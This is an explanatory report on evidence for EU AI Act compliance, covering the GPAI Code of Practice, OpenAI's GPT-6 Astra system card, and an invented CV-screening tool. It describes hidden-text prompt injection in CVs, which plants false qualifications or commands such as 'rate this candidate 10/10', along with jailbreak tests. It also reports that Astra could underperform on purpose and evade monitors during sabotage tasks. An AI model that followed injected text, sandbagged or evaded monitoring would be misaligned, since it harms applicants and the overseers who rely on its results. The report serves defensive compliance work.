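OpenAI did something similar with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability. It strengthened its safeguards because of this possibility and reports that it paused internal work that did not comply with them. It also planned to give only a group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions at first. The system card confirmed the "Critical" rating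 on 3 September.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule also covers further development and the signatory's own use of the model, so it cannot wait until launch to decide whether the risks are acceptable.

The main weakness of this system is that each company writes its own tiers. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces and cannot easily compare them. It proposes a public taxonomy that would show, without dictating, how each company decides what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing.

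She is right about comparison, since two companies could set very different thresholds for the same risk and both satisfy Measure 4.1 if they justified them well. But her claim that nobody compels providers to disclose such choices as decisions is too strong for signatories. They must explain the decision to release in the Model Report and keep track of other key decisions in case the AI Office asks about them.

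### From claim to evidence for cyber misuse

The table shows how a provider could support a claim that its new model does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. All the figures, tiers and rules are invented for illustration.

| Step | Illustrative entry | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenario | A criminal group with ordinary hacking skills uses the public version to take over a hospital's network and demand a ransom | Police and security reports, expert interviews |
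| Risk tier | A model reaches tier 3 if, without safeguards, it takes over a well-defended test network in 50% of runs. It reaches tier 4 if it can do so while human defenders respond | The Framework and its changelog |
| Red-team result | With safeguards off and the best available tools, the model succeeds in 4 of 20 runs, or 20% | Logs of all 20 runs, model version, settings |
| Margin for capability | The upper 95% limit on the success rate is about 40%. The provider adds 15 percentage points for better tools after release. The total is 55%, so it treats the model as tier 3 | The calculation, retests of earlier models with newer tools |
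| Safeguard test | Testers find two ways past the filters, and the provider fixes both. A second team adapts its attacks for 400 hours and cannot get help with the whole operation | Prompts, responses, fixes, the testers' skills and hours |
| Margin for safeguards | The provider estimates that the criminals would spend up to 150 hours on the filters. Its rule for tier 3 is that safeguards must withstand twice that effort | The basis for the 150-hour estimate |
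| Decision | The provider releases the model with filters and account monitoring, and keeps the unfiltered version in-house | The reasons, and the names of those who approved the release |
| Condition for reopening | Someone gets past the filters in under 300 hours, monitoring finds an attack like the one in the scenario, or the model succeeds against human defenders | Bug-bounty reports, monitoring data, repeat tests |

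Without the margin for capability, the provider would have placed the model below tier 3 on the measured 20% and might have released it with weaker safeguards. The 15-point margin needs its own evidence, however. The provider could retest older models with tools that appeared after their release and measure how much their scores rose. Measure 4.1 specifically mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments.

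The 150-hour estimate is easier to dispute. Ten professionals working full-time for three months, like the attackers in the Code's security rules, would have nearly 5,000 hours. A 400-hour test provides little evidence about whether the filters would stop them, so if the provider thought such a group might misuse the model, it would need a separate scenario and a much longer test. The provider would also have to test the model against human defenders before claiming that the model had not reached tier 4.

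A regulator can question any of these steps without rejecting the whole file. If researchers find a way past the filters in 40 hours and publish it, the red-team result and the tier are still valid, but the safeguard test no longer supports release and the provider has to reopen the decision.

### What the provider must keep for ten years

Measure 10.1 requires documentation that is more detailed than the Model Report and that the AI Office can request. It describes the model's architecture, how other software integrates the model, the evaluations and their results, and the safeguards. The provider must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

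The provider must also keep track of its risk-management processes, its key decisions and its reasons for relying on particular methods. It can store this information in different places, as long as it can compile it on request. The Code sets no retention period for this second group of records, although an investigator may need them most. For example, an investigator asking in 2032 why a company released a model in 2026 will want to know which objections its staff raised and who overruled them.

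The ten-year rule covers a detailed description of each evaluation but does not mention the raw prompts and responses. A provider should keep those too, since it could not supply further random samples without them.

The Code's Transparency chapter separately requires a Model Documentation Form, which signatories must also keep for ten years. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the form covers topics such as licensing, training data and energy use. It is a technical description of the model and does not replace the safety argument in the Model Report.

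### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card compared with Measure 7.3

The AI Office treats Model Reports as confidential, so outsiders must rely on published summaries and system cards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because OpenAI has signed the Code and has publicly explained how its safety work matches it, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

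The table compares Measure 7.3 with the card's overview and its chapters on training, internal use, model safety and robustness. The card also has an alignment section and several appendices. An item missing from a public card does not prove a breach, since OpenAI may have given it to the AI Office.

| Item in Measure 7.3 | In these parts of the card | What the Model Report must provide |
|---|---|---|
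| How the provider identified risks | A "Critical" cyber rating under OpenAI's own framework | The process for finding other systemic risks |
| Assumptions about use | Tests in browsing, coding and office settings; a warning that difficult test cases do not represent ordinary use | Uncertainties about how customers will use the model and build it into products |
| Risk modelling | A description of the attacks the model could carry out | The results of modelling how each risk could lead to harm |
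| Risk estimates | Some tests with safeguards and some without | Estimated probability and severity, and a comparison with and without safeguards |
| Evaluation results and methods | Scores, comparisons with earlier models, and explanations of how OpenAI scored its jailbreak tests | All relevant results, with tasks, scoring, elicitation and any human baselines |
| Random samples | Examples of the model's reasoning, added to illustrate particular behaviour | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation |
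| Access for evaluators | Gray Swan named as a partner in prompt-injection tests | Access and resources for each internal and outside team |
| "Similarly safe or safer" exception | Unlikely to apply to the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released | A justification, if the provider uses the exception |
| Safeguards and limitations | Filters, monitoring, stricter refusals for high-risk users, and known weaknesses in monitoring | How the safeguards meet the Code's requirements, including under attack |
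| Security | Encryption, access controls and isolation | The attackers the security should stop, and how it would stop them |
| Development over six months | A commitment to keep studying whether monitoring works | Planned techniques, expected capabilities and new safeguards |

The card is most informative about limitations, including some that a company wanting only to advertise its safeguards would have left out. OpenAI reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when researchers told it to evade the monitors, and that it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks.

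The jailbreak results are harder to interpret. In one test, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had designed to break earlier GPT models, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, those earlier models were bound to score poorly. Part of Astra's lead may therefore come from the choice of prompts. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which guards against memorisation but does not remove this advantage.

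A second test is more convincing because the attackers could respond to the model's answers. OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt up to a set limit, so the result accounts for repeated tries. However, both tests left out the public product's extra filters, so they do not measure the risk that remains after release.

OpenAI also reports that the share of indirect prompt injection attempts resisted in its automated tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, down from about 98%.

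The card's changelog is similar to the one Measure 7.6 requires for updates to the Model Report. In September, OpenAI corrected health-test scores that a configuration error had affected, expanded on the limitations of its alignment tests and removed a comparison chart that it considered confusing. The entries have dates but no version numbers. An auditor who read only the current card would not see the chart, so the provider should keep every earlier version.

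On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix about Dots, its always-on agents powered by Astra. An agent that works continuously creates opportunities for misuse and error that a chatbot does not. Launching such agents probably counts as a material change in how people use the model, which is one of the Code's example reasons for updating the Model Report.

### Published reporting standards

Companies describe their tests differently, which makes their reports hard to compare. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting evaluations of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Its developers started from an earlier checklist for such reports, added common shortcomings they had noticed, and revised the result after specialists commented on it. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partially satisfies, and none otherwise.

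STREAM measures how well a company explains its tests, so a thorough report on a dangerous model could get full marks. A total score can also hide the most important omission, since a report that explained everything except elicitation could still score well. The AI Office would learn more from the individual grades.

A follow-up study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), applied the STREAM standard to three model reports from spring 2025. All three predated STREAM, so the study does not show whether companies followed it. One of the study's aims was to identify which of STREAM's recommendations are difficult to implement.

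METR has published a sample framework that a provider can use to draft its general rules for tiers and safeguards, while STREAM can be used to report a particular chemical or biological test. Neither replaces the Code's own list, and a provider would have to adapt STREAM to report tests for cyber offence, manipulation or loss of control.

### Who has signed, and what others must show

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because the company had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A year earlier, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) had reported about 26 signatories.

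Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list. A smaller company on the list does not necessarily follow the safety chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that chapter is optional for signatories that neither develop a model with systemic risk nor plan to.

A provider that has not signed the Code does not have to produce a Model Report, but it must still show by other means that it complies with Article 55. One practical approach would be to explain, for each of the Code's measures, what the provider does instead and why that works at least as well.

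Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. He says the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. That would make the Code a benchmark even for companies that rejected it, although their legal duties come from the Act. A company that has not signed could refuse to supply five random samples per evaluation because Article 55 does not mention them, but it would then need to give the Office another way to check its scoring.

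## The risk-management file for a high-risk system

The provider of a high-risk system writes and keeps its own risk-management file and shows it to a regulator on request. It has no equivalent of the Code of Practice to follow and does not send a Model Report to the AI Office. "Risk-management file" here means the linked records that show how the provider found, tested and reduced each risk and how it monitors those risks. The Act does not define the term, and the requirements are mainly in Articles 9, 15 and 17 and Annex IV.

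Suppose a small company sells software that scores CVs against a job description and gives recruiters a ranked shortlist. The scoring runs on a language model that the company licenses from a large developer. Some applicants hide text in their CVs to raise their scores. All figures for this tool are invented.

Annex III covers software intended to analyse and filter job applications. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat such a system as high-risk whether or not a person takes part in the decision, so the toolmaker cannot avoid the high-risk rules by leaving the final decision to a recruiter. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft deals only with classification and that guidance on the obligations will follow; for now, the toolmaker has to work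 from the Act's articles.

### The risk process in Article 9

Article 9 limits the risk-management process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The file for a hiring tool therefore covers the tool's unrequested preference for graduates of certain universities, but not an employer's own decision to interview only those graduates.

The article also sets an order for the measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the remaining risks and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For hidden text, the design measure could be software that passes only the visible words of a CV to the model. A control could warn the recruiter when a file contains hidden text, and the instructions could explain what the warning means.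 A provider that only told recruiters to watch for manipulated CVs would have skipped the design measures and controls.

A measure against one risk can create another, and Article 9 requires the provider to consider how its measures interact. If the tool rejected every CV with hidden text, it would also reject honest applicants whose word processor had left invisible fragments in the file. Removing the hidden text and scoring the rest is safer, but the toolmaker must still check that ordinary CVs keep all their visible words.

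The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. This matters for a hiring tool if employers use it to select apprentices.

### What applicants hide in their CVs

The toolmaker needs evidence about real attacks to design a realistic test. *ResumeShield* (2026), which presents a benchmark for attacks on CV screening, cites a study of about 200,000 real CVs from a commercial screening company. About 1% contained hidden injections, and the share had risen over the previous one to two years. One common technique is to write text in the same colour as the background.

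*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that applicants who hide text in their resumes to influence screening software overwhelmingly insert false qualifications or keywords, such as ten years of experience with a programming language, rather than commands like "rate this candidate 10/10". A test that used only commands would miss the more common method.

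The effect of manipulation also depends on the competition between applicants. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found that manipulation worked best when applicants had similar qualifications and few of them cheated. The benefit shrank rapidly as more applicants cheated. When qualifications differed, manipulation had less effect on average but could still lift a weaker applicant above a stronger one near the cut-off. GPT-4o-mini largely resisted hidden self-promotion but was more vulnerable to commands, while DeepSeek-V3.2 responded to both.

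### Setting the threshold and the scoring rule

According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The Act does not specify which metric to use, how many trials are enough, or whether to compare the threshold with the observed rate or with a statistical upper limit. The provider has to decide all of this before the first attack and be able to prove that it did.

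The scoring rule can change the result more than the attacks do. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) counts an attack as successful if it improves the applicant's assessment at all, while *ResumeShield* counts only attacks that change the screening outcome. Under the looser rule, an attack that moves an applicant from 190th place to 189th succeeds, even though no recruiter will see the CV. The stricter rule measures the harm more closely, because another applicant loses a spot on the shortlist only if the altered CV reaches it.

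This is how the toolmaker could record the hazard from start to finish:

| Field | Entry (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Text that a recruiter cannot see raises an applicant's rank |
| People harmed | Applicants who lose a place on the shortlist, and employers who interview less suitable people |
| Scenario | An applicant copies hidden text from an online guide into a CV for a job with 200 applicants |
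| Protocol | 600 attacks, using ten hiding techniques on 60 CVs that normally rank just below the shortlist. Half add commands and half add false qualifications. An attack succeeds if the altered CV reaches the shortlist and the original does not |
| Threshold | A success rate of no more than 1%, judged by the one-sided 95% upper bound. The toolmaker set this two weeks before the test |
| First result | 42 of 600 attacks succeeded (7%) |
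| Failed fix | An instruction telling the model to ignore commands in CVs. 29 of 600 attacks still succeeded |
| Second fix | Software compares the text in the file with an image of the page and removes words that are not visible |
| Retest | 3 of 600 new attacks succeeded (0.5%), all using very pale grey text. The upper bound is about 1.3% |
| Residual risk | Above the threshold on the chosen rule, so not yet acceptable |
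| Monitoring signal | The monthly share of CVs with hidden text. Any such CV that reaches a shortlist goes to a reviewer |
| Owner | The head of product, by name. The security lead signs the test reports |

The failed fix belongs in the file because it shows why the toolmaker chose the second one. Telling a model to ignore commands does little against false qualifications, because they are not commands. Without this record, an engineer who joins the company later might try the same fix again.

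The retest uses new attacks because engineers may have tuned the fix to the original ones. The toolmaker should also rerun the original 600 to compare the versions directly. It needs to score each unaltered CV several times in both tests, since a language model's scores vary and a borderline applicant may reach the shortlist by chance.

### Why 3 successes in 600 do not meet a 1% threshold

The observed rate after the fix is 3 out of 600, or 0.5%, which is half the threshold and suggests that the tool passes. The result is not conclusive, because if the true rate were exactly 1%, the toolmaker would still see three or fewer successes about 15% of the time.

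The one-sided 95% upper bound takes this into account. It is the true rate p at which three or fewer successes would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^600 + 600p(1 − p)^599 + 179,700p²(1 − p)^598 + 35,820,200p³(1 − p)^597 = 0.05

The solution is about 1.3%. The test therefore does not show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is 1% or lower.

The test was too small. With 600 attacks, the tool could pass only if no more than one succeeded. Even if the true success rate of attacks were 0.5%, the tool would have had only about a 20% chance of passing. With 2,000 attacks, up to 12 could succeed, and the same tool would have about a 79% chance. The toolmaker should have made this calculation when it set the threshold.

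If the toolmaker adds more attacks now, it should fix their number in advance and report the outcome whatever it is. Another 200 attacks with no successes would bring the upper bound just below 1%, but a toolmaker that keeps adding attacks until the tool passes no longer has 95% confidence in the result.

The most useful finding, which the average does not show, is that all three successes used pale grey text. The toolmaker tried this technique on 60 CVs, so it worked 5% of the time, with an upper bound of about 12%. An applicant who learns that it works will use it rather than pick one of the ten techniques at random. Because all the successes came from one technique, the 600 attacks may also not have been fully independent, in which case 1.3% is too low.

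An honest entry could read: "The observed success rate fell from 7% to 0.5%. This test does not show that the true rate is below our 1% threshold. The remaining successful attacks all used pale grey text, a weakness we have not yet fixed." The toolmaker could improve the tool and run a larger test. If it instead switched its criterion to the observed rate after seeing the result, an auditor would have reason to distrust the rest of the file. If it released the tool anyway, it would have to explain why a risk above its own limit was acceptable.

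The file should also estimate how many people the success rate would affect. If the tool reads a million CVs a year and 1% contain hidden text, there are 10,000 attempts. About 50 would succeed at a rate of 0.5%, and about 130 at 1.3%. Each time, an honest applicant could lose a place. The toolmaker should treat these figures as rough estimates, because they assume that real attacks resemble the tested ones and that the applicants are as close to the shortlist as those in the test.

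### Resilience to attack under Article 15

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to resist unauthorised outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to alter its outputs. Applicants may submit a CV, but nobody has authorised them to instruct the ranking software, so commands hidden in a CV seem to be covered. It is less clear whether hidden false qualifications are covered, since an applicant could also lie in visible text. However, hiding them still exploits a weakness in the tool, which reads text that the recruiter cannot see.

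The article does not name prompt injection, but its list includes inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. *ResumeShield* notes that OWASP, a software-security project, ranks prompt injection first among the risks for applications built on language models, so a provider could hardly claim that it did not foresee the attack.

Where appropriate, the technical measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" such attacks. The hidden-text filter covers only prevention, so the file should also explain how the tool detects an attack that gets through, how the employer can restore the correct ranking, and who repairs the weakness.

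Some of this information has to reach employers. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and Article 13 adds the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and users can expect. The instructions must also mention known circumstances that could affect those levels. An employer should therefore learn about the pale grey text, though the provider can leave out details that would help applicants exploit it.

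A successful attack can also affect later rankings. If the toolmaker adjusts its software using recruiters' past choices, a manipulated CV that led to an interview becomes an example of a good CV. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing future inputs in this way.

### Quality management and named owners

Article 17 requires a quality management system with 13 elements. They include the frequency of tests, data management, the handling of modifications, and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. A small company may keep the system proportionate to its size, but must still apply the rigour needed for a compliant product.

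The law therefore requires the provider to allocate responsibilities and requires the responsible people to sign test reports, but it does not require a named owner for every hazard. Naming one is good practice because a risk assigned to "the engineering team" can remain open for months without anyone having to explain why.

The toolmaker could adapt the Code of Practice's more detailed scheme for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For the hiring tool, the head of product could own the risk while an engineer monitors it, a director oversees them, and someone outside the product team checks the evidence. In a company of five people, one person may have several of these roles, but the person who wants to release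 the tool should not be the only one who checks the test.

### What Annex IV demands and what good practice adds

Annex IV lists nine items for the technical documentation. The middle column shortens the amended text in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, and the last column gives advice.

| Item in Annex IV | Required by law | Good practice for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, version, links with other software, instructions for use | The exact version and settings of the licensed model in each release |
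| 2. Development and testing | Design choices, third-party components, planned changes, test data and metrics, test logs, and dated and signed test reports | Versioned prompts and test CVs, raw scores, the scoring rule, and fixes that failed |
| 3. Functioning and control | Limitations, accuracy overall and for specific groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, human oversight | Results for each hiding technique and type of job |
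| 4. Metrics | Why the performance metrics suit the system | The reasons for choosing 1%, with proof of the date |
| 5. Risk management | A detailed description of the Article 9 system | One entry per hazard, each with a named owner |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the system's life | A note of which old results each change affects |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | An explanation for each requirement that no standard covers |
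| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | The software version that the declaration covers |
| 9. Monitoring | The monitoring system, including the plan | A link from each warning sign to the test that suggested it |

The second item is the most useful to an auditor, but the annex requires "test logs" without defining them. A spreadsheet with 600 lines marked "success" or "failure" might satisfy the wording, but it would not let anyone check whether the toolmaker scored the attacks correctly, or let the toolmaker reanalyse the results later.

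A signature shows who takes responsibility for a report and, if the date is reliable, when that person signed it, but it does not show that the company included every test. A numbered list of all test runs, including abandoned ones, would make a missing report easier to notice.

Test logs are part of the technical documentation, so the provider must keep them for ten years, not the six-month minimum for logs from ordinary use. If an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must supply the documents in an official EU language that the authority can easily understand, so it may need to translate a file it wrote in English.

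### What the toolmaker can borrow from the model's provider

The toolmaker did not train the model and has no reason to repeat every test of it. It can use the model provider's results to choose between models, learn their known weaknesses and decide which attacks to try first. If the provider has shown that its model often follows instructions in the documents it reads, the toolmaker knows that it needs a defence outside the model.

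The provider of a hiring tool cannot use the underlying model's attack success rate as the tool's own. For instance, participants in Gray Swan's competition on indirect attacks were trying to make agents take harmful actions, not to raise a CV's rank. The tool's result also depends on software that the model provider has never seen. If that software removes hidden qualifications from a CV before the model reads it, a weaker model may be adequate. Even a resistant model offers little protection if the hidden qualifications reach it looking like ordinary text.

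The toolmaker therefore has to run its own tests on:

- how the software extracts text from each file format it accepts;
- how hidden text affects the final ranking, with one manipulated CV and with several;
- whether applicants from different groups receive different scores for equivalent CVs;
- whether recruiters notice the warnings and correct the ranking.

The toolmaker remains legally responsible for the model even though it cannot fully examine it. Even the results it can reuse may be hard to obtain, because the Act does not require the model's provider to share them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* argues that the Code of Practice does little to change this, because its documentation form largely follows the Act's own minimum lists.

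Article 25 gives the maker of a high-risk system some leverage over its model supplier. The two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. The contract should cover known weaknesses to prompt injection, permission to run attacks, and advance notice before the supplier changes or retires a model version. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which would help a small company with little power to negotiate.

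If the toolmaker instead turns a finished general-purpose system, such as a chatbot service, into a hiring tool, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then share documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. The toolmaker should therefore check the terms of use before writing any software.

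### Which changes make old results stale

A test result describes one version of the tool under particular conditions. A tool that undergoes a "substantial modification" after release needs a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if the first conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this definition to a retailer that buys a tool for screening applicants. The retailer later uses it to judge employees for promotion as well, feeds in performance reviews and adds an analysis of video recordings. If these changes were not foreseen in the first assessment, they are probably a substantial modification. If an employer makes such changes itself, it becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties.

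Schnurr's other cases are harder to classify. The employer may retrain the tool on the past year's applications, or change the scoring weights and shortlist cut-off in the settings the toolmaker supplied. The toolmaker may replace the underlying language model with a newer version. In each case, the classification depends largely on what the first assessment covered, which gives a provider a reason to define that assessment's scope broadly.

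Annex IV limits that freedom by requiring a detailed description of planned changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. Writing only "we may replace the model" therefore seems inadequate. A better plan would list the tests a new model must pass, their thresholds, and the kinds of change the plan does not cover.

Results can go stale even when no new assessment is necessary. The table gives the likely effects for the hiring tool.

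| Change | Results that go stale | Results that probably still hold |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the licensed model, or new standing instructions for it | Accuracy, fairness and attack success rates | Tests of whether the software removes hidden text before the model reads it |
| A change to the hidden-text filter | Attack success rates, and checks that ordinary CVs keep their visible text | Fairness results for CVs that the filter leaves unchanged |
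| A new file format | None, but the old tests do not cover the new format | Results for the old formats, if the software handles them as before |
| A lower shortlist cut-off | The attack success rate, because different CVs now reach the shortlist | Raw scores, which may allow a new calculation without new attacks |
| Use for jobs in another language | Accuracy, fairness and attack success rates, for that language | Results for the original language |
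| A newly published hiding technique | The claim that the tests cover known techniques | Results for the techniques already tested |

Schnurr explains that under the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to EU product rules, a new assessment need not repeat tests of aspects that a modification does not affect. The provider does have to explain why an aspect is unaffected, which is difficult with a language model because a new version may be more accurate on average but also easier to manipulate. When the model changes, rerunning the whole automated suite probably takes less work than justifying which parts to skip.

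Schnurr also suggests learning from draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. Under that guidance, the questions are whether a software update creates new ways to attack a product and whether it changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The toolmaker could answer these questions in a few lines for every release, which would give an auditor a history of its decisions, including decisions not to retest.

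A similar problem arises when different employers use the tool at the same time. One may accept only PDF files and shortlist 20 people, while another accepts several formats and shortlists five. Ferrario argues that the Act has a test for whether a system remains the same over time, but none for whether two copies in use at once count as the same. He proposes comparing what the copies are for, which requirements they must meet to work properly, and how well they meet them. The toolmaker could then reuse a result for both employers only if the differences in their settings did not affect it. Ferrario offers this as a way to structure the argument and has not tested it as a compliance procedure.

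### Studies that turn the Act into checks

Several research teams have tried to turn the Act's general wording into checklists for providers. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) divide the duties into 11 requirements and attach checks to each. They separate controls, such as documents and procedures, from tests of how the system behaves, and note whether each check concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the finished product.

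This makes gaps easier to see. For example, a hiring tool's file might contain many tests of the model and none of the finished product. But the checks are broad. The only check for robustness to attack is whether the provider conducts adversarial testing to uncover weaknesses, so an afternoon of amateur attempts could count. All seven checks for human oversight are controls rather than tests, but a provider can learn whether recruiters correct the tool's mistakes only by testing the recruiters.

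In the more detailed recruitment study, Italian researchers worked with developers and compliance staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a recruitment system that uses another company's language model without further training. They divided Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and wrote 488 accompanying questions. One question is which features of an applicant the provider assumes will predict job performance. A provider could answer it by keeping its prompts and removing one feature at a time to see how the score changes.

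The researchers also mark evidence that is available only when the toolmaker can examine an open model. A toolmaker that licenses a closed model can use these marks to see which evidence it will lack, then either ask the supplier for that evidence or design a test that needs no access to the model's internals. The paper illustrates the questions with a simplified example and leaves empirical evaluation to later work, so it does not show that companies using the questions produce better files. A small company may also find 488 questions too many to answer carefully.

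In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can do part of this work. Their open-source tool, TERE4AI, reads a system's documentation, determines its risk level and uses a language model to write requirements that cite the Act. A second model checks them. The team chose two systems from 128 public repositories, one that ranks CVs and one that analyses medical images. TERE4AI produced 250 requirements, and five experts in AI ethics rated a sample of 37.

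A majority of the experts considered all 37 requirements correct and complete, 35 clear and 36 specific to the system. The experts gave almost everything a high score, so the ratings do not show which requirements were better or worse. The standard measure of agreement was slightly below zero for correctness and completeness. The judge model matched the experts' majority on both, but a judge that approved every requirement would have matched it too.

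The scores are also limited because the experts were not lawyers and only compared each requirement with the provisions it cited. They did not check whether TERE4AI had cited the right provisions or left any out. Some weaker requirements came from rules that apply only in certain cases. In two of these requirements, one expert objected that the word "must" created an obligation that the Act does not state. A toolmaker that copied such a requirement into its file could spend money on something optional, such as testing in real-world conditions.

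TERE4AI never reads a system's code. For the CV-ranking system, it read only three documentation files, and 38 of the 44 facts it looks for remained unknown. Five of the 18 sampled requirements for that system named specific program files, but none of the experts opened those files. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues do not claim legal compliance and present the output as a first set of requirements for people to review. For the CV-ranking system, that review would need a lawyer to decide which rules apply and an engineer to check that the software does what the risk-management file describes.

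## How auditors and regulators judge the evidence

For most high-risk systems, the provider's own review of its file is the official assessment before release. Regulators see the file only if they later ask for it. General-purpose models don't need approval before release either, so in both regimes most scrutiny comes after the provider decides to release.

### Who assesses a high-risk system before release

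Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. Article 43 determines who carries it out.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometric ones, such as hiring tools | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own "common specifications" | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
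| Other biometric systems | A notified body, or the market surveillance authority if the users are police, migration or asylum authorities |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as many medical devices | Normally a notified body, under the product's own law |

A provider that assesses itself must review its quality management system and documentation, and check that its development process and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, the symbol indicating that a product meets EU requirements.

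A notified body applies the same requirements but does not have to accept the provider's tests. It can ask for more evidence, run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory and, as a last resort, examine the trained model. Notified bodies do not review hiring tools, so if the provider chose easy attacks for its tests, no outsider is likely to notice before employers start using the tool.

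According to Orrick, the AI Office is responsible for conformity assessments of the systems under its exclusive supervision, with some exceptions. This presumably applies to systems that need an outside assessment, since Article 43 has providers assess the others themselves.

After release, a market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and datasets behind a high-risk system. It can see the source code only if this is necessary to assess conformity and checks based on the data and documents have failed or proved insufficient. A provider with a thorough file is therefore less likely to have to hand over its code. Under the rules for the scientific panel, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, national authorities should be able to call on the panel's experts, which would help those that lack technical staff.

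Under Article 82, an authority can order a provider to take corrective action on a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

### What a European standard would change

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity for the requirements the standard covers. The presumption begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. A regulator can still rebut the presumption, for example by showing that applicants can easily manipulate a hiring tool even though its provider followed the standard.

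CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, have been drafting standards for the Act. The three that matter most for red-team evidence are prEN 18228 on risk management, prEN 18286 on quality management and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity. The quality-management draft was the first to go out for public comment, in October 2025. That month the two organisations adopted a faster procedure, which they hoped would deliver the main standards by the end of 2026.

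In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, still described the standards as delayed. A provider can use a draft standard to organise its work, but a draft gives no presumption of conformity.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a separate project on red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-7, which was still under development in 2025. A finished standard would give a presumption of conformity with the Act only if the European standards organisations adopted it and the Commission cited it. Without those steps, it could still help a provider show that its method follows accepted practice.

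The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws. Orrick explains that a company subject to both would then need to follow only one set of standards. This would help the maker of an AI medical device more than the maker of a hiring tool, because no such product law covers hiring tools.

A standard could specify how to design an attack test, record it and calculate the margin of error. The people writing a general standard would find it much harder to decide whether a 1% chance of manipulation is acceptable in recruitment, so providers would probably still have to defend some thresholds themselves.

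### What following the Code proves

Under the Code of Practice, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with Articles 53 and 55, so the AI Office may still find that a signatory fell short of the Act. However, Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. That could reduce the fine for a provider that made an honest mistake, but it might not help one that signed and then ignored its commitments.

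The standard of proof also changes over time, because Article 55 ties evaluation methods to the state of the art. For high-risk systems, Article 8 refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which probably changes more slowly because new methods take time to gain acceptance.

A model provider might have relied in early 2025 on an attack success rate near zero, measured with fixed attacks. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues showed that adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences they tested. Their finding does not prove that the provider broke the law when it ran its test, but by 2026 the provider should have repeated the test with adaptive attacks or explained in its Model Report why the old result still holds.

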